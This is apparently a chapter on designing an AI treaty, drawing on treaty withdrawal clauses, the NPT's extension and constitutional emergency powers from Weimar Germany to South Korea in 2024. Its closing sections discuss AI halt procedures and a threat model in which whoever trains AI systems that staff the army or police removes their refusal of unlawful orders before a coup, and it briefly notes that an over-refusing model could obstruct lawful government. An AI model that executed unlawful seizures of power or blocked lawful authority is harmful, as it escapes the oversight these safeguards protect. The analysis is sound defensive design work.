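Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a fixed-term promise can be more credible than a permanent one, because each party may expect to keep wanting the deal for five years but not for fifty. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. A country's quota also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African growers, whose production was rising fast, wanted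 room to expand. Each year, a permanent division would have given the African growers more reason to break it. With a limited term, every country could accept the quotas until the agreement ended and then bargain again. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

Koremenos predicts that states will choose fixed terms when they can't tell how the gains from an agreement will shift, and her statistical tests support this. But the tests don't measure whether fixed terms make states keep their promises. The coffee agreement's quotas collapsed in 1989 and prices fell sharply, which hurt growers. Koremenos still counts the end of the cartel as a success because the problems it addressed had been solved, above all the American fear that Latin American economies would collapse during the Cold War.

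The argument works best when a treaty divides gains among parties who will all still have bargaining power at the next round. A Kenyan grower who had done badly under one agreement still had coffee to sell when the next was negotiated. If an AI treaty stops a country from using its lead to dominate the others, that country could wait until the treaty expires and dominate them then.

### From 25 years to permanence

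The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began with a fixed term and later became permanent. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while all other members promise not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last forever, but Italy, West Germany and other countries did not want to give up the bomb on those terms. The two sides compromised by agreeing to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970 (Selezneva 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*).

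The drafters let that conference decide only whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, by a majority of the parties. The conference could not end the treaty at once, and no government would have to ratify the decision at home.

When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995, they could not agree on how to hold a vote on extending it. Canada had been collecting signatures for indefinite extension, and by the third week more than half the parties had signed. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then asked the parties to agree that a majority existed, which even opponents could hardly deny. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, calls this device ingenious. On 11 May the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote.

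The states without nuclear weapons gave up a good deal of bargaining power when they agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Until then they could have granted a short extension and made the next one depend on progress towards disarmament. In return they got political promises, including stronger reviews, a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Some members have argued that the extension was conditional on these promises, but none has found a way to reverse it. Countries without an AI industry should be wary of a similar trade, in which they give up an expiry date immediately and the leading powers fulfil their promises later.

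The NPT's members still review it every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus, but their last three attempts have failed. In 2015 the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest attempt failed on 22 May, after four weeks, largely because of one sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

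The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that the reviews should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. That would help, but any country can still raise a grievance at a meeting where everyone must agree. The treaty at least stayed in force after each failure. If the members had needed consensus to renew it every five years after 1995, it could have lapsed as early as 2005, when another review ended without an agreed document.

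### Reviews with something to decide

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, including seven that claimed parts of the continent. They banned military activity there and agreed not to press territorial claims while the treaty lasted. The treaty has no end date. During its first 30 years, the states with voting rights could amend it only unanimously. Since June 1991, any of them has been able to call a review conference, where a majority can approve changes.

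An approved change still needs ratification by every state with voting rights, so one holdout can block it. But if the change has not taken effect within two years, any party may withdraw two years after giving notice. Although the treaty has no general right of withdrawal, this provision lets a frustrated majority warn a holdout that the whole arrangement may collapse.

No member has called the conference. In 1991, the first year they could have, the members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans mining. Three years earlier they had agreed on a convention to permit mining under controls, but it failed when Australia and France refused to ratify it. From 2048 any member can demand a conference to review the protocol, and people sometimes mistake that date for the ban's expiry. Lifting the ban would also require binding rules on mining to be in force. The protocol has an exit like the treaty's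 because the United States objected to a draft that would have let any one country keep the ban for ever. If members adopt a change to the ban and it has not taken effect after three years, any of them can leave on two years' notice.

Thirty years probably gave the Antarctic Treaty's members time to get used to cooperating. Cooperation was also easier because there was little urgency to mine under two kilometres of ice. AI offers much larger and quicker rewards, so an AI treaty would face a kind of pressure that the Antarctic clauses have not.

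The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a review can change a treaty's limits quickly. Expert panels report to the members at least every four years. The members can then tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The new limit binds all members, including those that opposed it, about six months later. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

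In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol promised to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to end production in developed countries by 1996. Industry had found substitutes by then, which made agreement much easier. Still, the procedure would suit a limit on computing power, because experts could report on the number and members could vote on it without also having to agree on a joint statement about wider political disputes, such as those in the Middle East.

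### An end date with nothing after it

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more. They extended it in 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits.

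New START did not allow a second extension, and a replacement treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. The two governments had not formally agreed to this when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its expiry left no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

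New START's end date let a limit lapse that both sides had said they could accept. If the treaty had had unlimited duration, one side would have had to end it openly, which might have been enough to save it for a few years. Unlimited duration would not have restored inspections, though, and it does not prevent withdrawal. The United States left an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, which had no end date, in August 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The drafters of New START could have done more good with a clause that kept the limits in place while the parties negotiated a successor, as Intelsat's interim agreement did.

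### What notice periods have bought

States have left several well-known agreements by giving notice. The periods range from three months to two years.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who gave notice, and when | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan, December 1934 | December 1936, for all parties |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, March 1993 and January 2003 | Disputed |
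| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States, December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, June 2025; Finland, July 2025; Poland, August 2025 | December 2025; January 2026; February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, November 2019 and January 2025 | November 2020; January 2026 |

A notice period can give a country time to reconsider or to elect a new government. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but no member could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). His successor rejoined, and the country was outside for only 107 days.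 The withdrawal clause gave much less protection after Trump returned to office in January 2025, because the three years had passed and he needed to give only one year's notice.

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal in June with one day of its three months' notice left. In January 2003 it declared that it would use up the remaining day. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one. As Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, which it has not done.

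Both the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let a party leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and require it to describe those events. The United States and the Soviet Union had limited their missile defences in the ABM Treaty so that neither could hope to attack first and survive retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal in 2001, citing the danger that other states and terrorists might acquire long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

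Little seemed to happen at first, and during the notice period Bush and Putin even signed a new treaty to cut their warheads. The day after the American exit took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with several warheads, which had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons that could evade missile defences and said that Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal, though he may have wanted them anyway. Anyone who had judged the exit after a year would have missed the largest consequence that Russia later attributed to it.

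Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty shows how much a party can prepare during a long notice period. The treaty had limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Under its terms, notice from one party ended it for all, since no navy would accept limits that a rival had escaped. Japanese designers were already at work on the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. The two years' notice had given every navy time to draw up plans, and Japan's rivals were probably better off than if Japan had left suddenly.

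The convention banning landmines has the strictest limits on when a state can leave. If a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. No country had left the convention before 2025, when five countries bordering Russia gave notice, citing the threat from Russia. Poland has since announced plans to make anti-personnel mines again. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave until the war ended. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and some other members objected.

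The wartime rule stops a country from dropping the ban just when it is most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a frightened country a reason to leave while still at peace. An AI treaty that forbade withdrawal during a crisis would create the same incentive, and governments would probably start leaving at the first sign of a crisis.

### Whether easy exit helps or harms

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to insurance, because more states will join a treaty, and may accept stricter duties, if they know they can leave one that turns out badly. But they may also leave as soon as the duties become inconvenient. If members expect that of one another, they have less reason to spend money on complying. Yet if drafters make exit very hard, states may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

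Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the treaties, or 3.5 per cent, lost any members, with an average of about eight withdrawals each. Many of the withdrawals were harmless, because states left one treaty when they joined its replacement. Others were bargaining tactics. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on their members, and later rejoined both.

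Governments seem to choose the details of exit clauses with some care. Koremenos and Allison Nau, whose 2010 study Helfer summarises, found that treaties had longer notice periods when each party could gain by cheating while the others complied. Treaties also had longer waiting periods before withdrawal was allowed when a party might later be tempted to break its word. Huikuri and Shim found something similar in 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. These treaties tended to bind both governments for longer when a democracy's companies were investing in a less democratic country. The investors' government seems to have accepted less freedom for itself to bind a partner it did not trust.

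There is weaker support for the idea that easy exit attracts members. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A long notice period makes it harder for others to leave suddenly, which may matter more to a state than being able to leave quickly itself. However, few agreements had such periods. States also preferred the kind of withdrawal clause they had signed before, so some may not have considered the clause at all.

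The political scientist Averell Schmidt has argued that withdrawing from a treaty damages a country's relations with the remaining members and makes later cooperation with them harder. This will matter to a country that needs those members for trade or defence, but might not matter to one that expects AI to make it self-sufficient.

None of this research settles whether easy exit makes treaties achieve less. Drafters choose exit clauses to suit the problem, so treaties with strict clauses may be those that states were already most tempted to leave. Comparing how many members each kind of treaty lost would confuse the effect of the clause with the reason drafters chose it.

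Drafters can also offer temporary relief from a treaty's obligations. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used an emergency clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994 to protect their industries from imports. Their trading partners were supposed to receive compensation or be free to retaliate, but Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation both became rare. A 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did so. In 1938, when Japan would not say how large its new battleships were, they used this provision to raise the limit together and kept the rest of the agreement.

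### Setting the terms of an AI treaty

The members of an AI treaty could give different parts of it different durations. A division of costs or computing power could expire after five years and then be renegotiated, like the coffee quotas. A ban on using AI to dominate other members should have no end date. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty leaves all of it unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the drafters want a member to be able to leave the cost-sharing arrangement but stay bound by the ban, they have to include that option in the treaty.

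The drafters must choose what happens to the fixed-term parts if nobody acts. Some investment treaties renew automatically unless a party gives notice within a set window. A party that wants to end the agreement must then say so in public, and the treaty can't lapse just because a legislature is deadlocked. Automatic renewal would suit inspections well, but a grant of power to the leading member should lapse unless the other members renew it.

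The right length for a notice period depends on whether the members are guarding against outsiders or one another. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken, so that members could respond before an outsider caught up with them. Members would want much longer notice of a withdrawal by one of their own, because a country that already has the chips could do a great deal in four months and might have prepared in secret beforehand. The drafters could require a year's notice for an ordinary exit and deal with outsiders through a clause like that of 1936, which would raise every member's limit only as much as an outsider's progress required. The departing country should have to keep admitting inspectors during the notice period so that its rivals can see what it is doing.

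Requiring a government to give reasons for leaving can be useful if the members must meet to hear them within, say, 30 days, because they will be able to fix some complaints. It will not stop a determined government from leaving. Under the stricter Antarctic approach, a member could leave only after others had blocked a change that most members had approved. Great powers would probably insist on a freer right to leave, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

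Finally, the drafters should decide what a departing member still owes. Under the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations that have already arisen from carrying it out, but a specific clause leaves less room for dispute. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Italy left in 2016, and a British oil company could still sue it the following year. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return from a country that leaves the NPT.

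A country can't convincingly return an AI model as it could a reactor part, because nobody can prove that it kept no copy. A clause requiring it to delete the files would be worth having but easy to break. Governments that build an AI system together would do better to make sure that no member ever holds a complete copy alone. They should also decide in advance whether one departure ends the treaty for everyone. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, so the last few members could still be bound by limits that no longer apply to their strongest rivals.

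## Emergency powers and how they have been used to overturn constitutions

A government may be able to escape a rule by declaring an emergency, without amending the rule or leaving the agreement. About nine in ten national constitutions contain an emergency clause, which suspends ordinary rules or widens executive power in a crisis. Drafters include one because an invasion or an earthquake may call for action within hours, while a parliament can take weeks to pass a law. But the clause is also a weak point, because a constitution might require two thirds of parliament to restrict free speech permanently, yet let a president suspend it with one signature.

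Leaving an emergency clause out of a constitution doesn't solve the problem. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that countries without such a clause are more likely to declare emergencies, other things being equal. Their leaders still face crises but have no written limits on how they may respond. Voigt defends emergency clauses as precommitment. Frightened citizens and politicians tend to overreact to rare disasters, so they may want to set limits on the response while they are calm. This defence works only if the clause restrains a government more than it empowers it.

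### What drafters have to decide

The Roman Republic had an early and strict form of emergency powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for six months at most and depended on the Senate for money. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none outstayed his term. But the six-month limit did not survive the civil wars that ended the Republic. The general Sulla took the title in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

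Drafters of modern constitutions have to decide who declares an emergency, who confirms it, how long it lasts, which provisions nobody may suspend and who can end it. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, traces how constitutions have dealt with these questions.

| Question | Provision | Earlier share of constitutions | Later share |
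|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The head of state may do so | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| Who confirms | Somebody else must approve | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| How long | A time limit, with the legislature controlling extensions | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| What nobody may suspend | Some rights stay in force | 5% (1979) | 26% (2010) |
| Who can end it | The legislature stays in being, because nobody may dissolve it | 4% (1979) | 15% (2017) |

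Bjørnskov and Voigt also built an index of emergency powers. Half of it measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare one, who must approve it and which events justify it. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament, censoring the media or seizing property. The index runs from 0, for the tightest limits, to 1, for none. Its average rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011, and Hungary's constitution of 2011 scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. The index covers only the constitutional text, so two countries with the same score may behave very differently in a crisis.

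### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution had few of the safeguards in the table. Article 48 allowed the president to take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order if it was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. He needed the signature of the chancellor or another minister, but he appointed both the chancellor and the ministers. The article set no time limit on these measures. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel any of them by majority vote, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag under Article 25.

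Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of its constitution more than a hundred times, against armed uprisings and later against economic collapse, and the republic survived. In July 1930 his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used them to enact budget measures that the Reichstag, the German parliament, had rejected. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. In the election that September, the Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107.

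After that, governments ruled mainly by decree. The Social Democrats could have helped cancel the decrees, but they feared another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued at least 60 emergency decrees. One of them removed the government of Prussia, which controlled Germany's largest police force.

Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 27 February an arsonist burned the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended the seven rights "until further notice" and let the national cabinet take over the powers of state governments. The police and Nazi paramilitaries arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

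Hitler still wanted an Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. This counted as a constitutional amendment, so two thirds of the Reichstag's members had to be present and two thirds of those present had to vote for it. In the 5 March election the Nazis and their Nationalist allies had won 340 of the 647 seats, 92 short of two thirds. But none of the 81 Communists could take their seats, because they were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were missing too. The Reichstag also changed its rules to count members absent without an excuse as present, so that a boycott could not block the vote.

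On 23 March, with stormtroopers lining the hall, the Reichstag passed the act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. Because only 538 members voted, Hitler needed 19 votes from outside his coalition, instead of the 92 he would have needed if every member had voted. He got about a hundred, mostly from the Catholic Centre Party, whose members were afraid or believed his promises. The 444 votes were more than two thirds of all 647 seats, so the act would have passed even if every absent member had come and voted no.

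The emergency decree let Hitler jail some of his opponents and frighten others before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, which in effect replaced the constitution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, but such a rule gives little protection when the government can choose which members are free to vote. The Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but by then the Reichstag had no opposition members and renewed it. After the war, West Germany's constitution barred amendments that would abolish democracy.

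Turkey's government also changed its constitution during an emergency, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared after a failed coup in July 2016. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports that the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved amendments that put the president in charge of the executive. Some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. Such a rule is easy to write and would at least have made Erdoğan end the emergency first.

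### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Germany and Turkey might be unusual cases. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A normal risk of 2 per cent a year, for example, would rise to 3.5 per cent. An earlier version, which they described in Good Authority, gave an increase of 59 per cent, so the exact size depends on the method. That version counted 54 episodes in which country experts judged that a democracy had substantially eroded or broken down.

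The link between states of emergency and democratic decline may not be causal. A violent uprising could both lead to an emergency and weaken democracy directly. A president who already plans to seize power may also declare an emergency as the first step. In *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney argues that emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises. Lührmann and Rooney accounted for influences such as economic development and inequality, but nobody can measure a president's secret intentions.

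Natural disasters offer a cleaner test of whether emergency powers harm democracy, because governments do not cause them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared after natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were. The turmoil itself may explain much of the decline, or emergency powers may be dangerous mainly when a government has opponents to use them against. Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government and a well-designed emergency clause.

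Stronger emergency powers may also fail to save lives in disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Allowing for how many people each disaster affected, they found more deaths where governments had greater emergency powers, although they had expected fewer. Half of the index of emergency powers they used measures a government's gains. In their main estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in that half is associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

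They also found almost no correlation between how disaster-prone a country is and how permissive its emergency clauses are, so geography is unlikely to explain the link between strong powers and deaths. Another result weakens the pretext explanation. The link was not significantly different when a government had declared an emergency, though it should have been stronger then if misuse of the powers were killing people. Perhaps governments that write themselves generous powers are also worse at organising rescues.

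Governments often ignore the limits in their own emergency clauses. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and breaches were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Surprisingly, emergencies were more often unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, possibly because governments in a hurry skipped this extra step.

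The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. Independent courts may have caught a larger share of breaches, in which case counting breaches is a poor way to compare countries.

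### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president can declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, but must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. The Reichstag had a similar power in 1930, but could not use it to restrain Hindenburg because he could dissolve the Reichstag. South Korea's 1987 constitution removed the president's power to dissolve the Assembly.

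President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, although there was no war. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. The army banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers and police blockaded its building. Some members climbed the fence to get in, while staff barricaded doors with furniture. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

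The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if soldiers had kept out another 40 members. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber. His troops did not do so. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that he had refused to help arrest politicians. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said he had told reinforcements not to cross the river to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

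The voting rule made these refusals effective by giving the soldiers a lawful reason to stop within hours, without having to decide for themselves whether the president was right. Without the refusals, the rule might have had no effect, because the members could not have met.

The duty to consult the cabinet did less to restrain Yoon on the night. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he called 11 cabinet members to his office, and that several testified he only told them what he had decided. He failed to call nine others or told them too late. The breach did help to convict him, and on 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for violating the cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest.

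That judgment is final, but Yoon also faces longer sentences. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), and he appealed. On 4 December an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 in another case, which concerned drones sent over Pyongyang around October 2024. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the flights were intended to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Rooney's argument predicts this behaviour, and a clause that only lists the events that justify an emergency can't prevent it.

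### Making each renewal harder

Yoon's emergency lasted a few hours, but others become routine. *Permanent Emergency* calls this the "exit problem", in which constitutions regulate how an emergency begins but set no limit on its renewal. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because each president had renewed it every year.

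The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he called a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive can act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature isn't sitting. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for two or three months. After that it lapses every two months unless a growing share of the legislature votes to continue it. In a legislature of 300 members, an emergency that begins on 1 March would run like this:

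| Period | Share required | Votes needed | Members who can end it by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 March | None | 0 | Not applicable |
| 8 March to 8 May | Majority | 151 | 150 |
| 8 May to 8 July | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| 8 July to 8 September | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Each two months from 8 September | 80% | 240 | 61 |

Ackerman thinks the rising threshold would change how politicians behave. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and against it later, when their votes are more likely to count. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers gently. But she also has a reason to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. He would also forbid the government to censor political speech or change the basic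 laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive. These limits would have prohibited much of what Hitler did in February and March 1933, but they could have stopped him only if someone had been able to enforce them.

A government could otherwise get around the timetable by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another, which would need only a simple majority again. In a footnote, Ackerman proposes that the threshold for a new emergency fall only as fast as it had risen. If the emergency above ended on 8 November for lack of an 80 per cent vote, a new one would need 80 per cent until 8 January, 70 per cent until 8 March and 60 per cent until 8 May. A careful drafter would also stop the executive from using its free week again during those months. These limits would let a small minority block the response to a real second attack, though few politicians would want to be seen doing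 so.

The timetable also depends on no party being overwhelmingly strong. South Africa's constitution has a simpler escalator, which requires a majority for the first stages and 60 per cent for each later extension of up to three months. In 1999 the ANC won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. By the end of 2025, El Salvador's legislature had renewed the state of emergency it declared in March 2022 more than 40 times. Bukele's party and its allies hold nearly every seat, so they could meet even Ackerman's top threshold.

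Poland instead limits an emergency to 90 days, with only one extension of 60 days. Ackerman objects that the danger may outlast the deadline, and that a government facing a real threat would then be tempted to break the law. His own rule allows an emergency to continue as long as almost everyone agrees it should.

### Emergency halts of AI

Companies have the best-developed emergency procedures for AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company also halts any process that triggers a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible default because the process stops if nobody is sure. TechSpot reported that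 OpenAI had earlier paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold.

OpenAI also decides when to start again. It promises to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who judge whether a restart is safe therefore work for the company that loses money while the system is off. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, which could give an outsider a say in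 that judgment.

A settlement among states could make a halt easy to order, since halting training unnecessarily usually does less harm than failing to halt it when the danger is real. For example, it could let any two of nine states stop all frontier training, including their own, for 14 days. The state leading in AI would have the most to lose from a halt, so a rival might call one just to catch up. The drafters could limit each state to one halt request a year unless an independent panel confirms that the danger was real.

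Deciding who may lift a halt is harder. If it expires on a fixed date, a developer can wait it out without fixing anything. But one rival could prolong it forever if all nine states had to agree to lift it. The drafters could let the panel end the halt once it finds that the developer has fixed the fault. Without that finding, lifting the halt might take eight votes in the first month, seven in the second and six after that. This reverses Ackerman's timetable, because this emergency measure restrains power and lifting it too soon may be the greater danger.

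His original timetable suits emergency measures that give somebody more power, such as letting one state run every member's data centres after an AI-driven cyberattack. With nine votes in total, the number required would rise from five to six, seven and then eight. As under the Roman rule, the state that proposes the measure should not receive the power. Nobody should be able to change the membership, the voting weights or the amendment rule until the emergency ends. The other members also need direct access to the system logs, because the state that reports an attack might have staged it.

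Even a week of sole control may be too long. Hitler took almost two months to get from the chancellorship to the Enabling Act, but a state with far more capable AI than its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage within days. It would be safer to let a single state order an immediate halt but require a vote before any state takes control of another's systems.

### When nobody can refuse

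South Korea's constitution worked partly because President Yoon needed thousands of people to carry out his orders. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, each with a one-in-five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 89 per cent. If copies of one AI model fill all ten posts and respond alike, the chance is 20 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the difference may be smaller. But Yoon's soldiers could also hesitate, pretend to misunderstand or walk slowly, and a government could choose AI systems that do none of these.

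Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. A well-trained model might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, and all its copies would refuse together. However, whoever controls the training could remove the refusal before a coup, and this would be easier to do in secret than changing soldiers' consciences. A model that refuses too readily could also obstruct a lawful government in a real emergency.

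Drafters could therefore reserve a few tasks for people, such as guarding the legislature, detaining its members and confirming an order to restart AI systems after a halt. A court or an opposition-led committee should be able to test how AI used by the police or the army responds to unlawful orders, and any change to that AI's instructions during an emergency should require the same body's approval. The legislature should also have a lawful way to meet elsewhere if soldiers or machines surround its building.

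## Making the parties keep the agreement

South Korea's legislature was able to end martial law in 2024 partly because soldiers and officials held back from stopping the vote. Every constitution depends on this kind of restraint. A president who commands an army could ignore the constitution, just as a state that leads in AI could ignore a treaty. Drafters therefore need to know why powerful people so often obey rules that nobody can force them to follow.

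### Why rulers obey a text

Unlike a contract, a constitution has no outside court to enforce it. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that it works more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Each driver keeps to the right because the others do, and anyone who switches mainly endangers himself. Similarly, if a politician set up a rival congress, officials, judges and taxpayers would go on dealing with the old one. Moving everybody to new institutions at once is hard, even when many people would prefer them.

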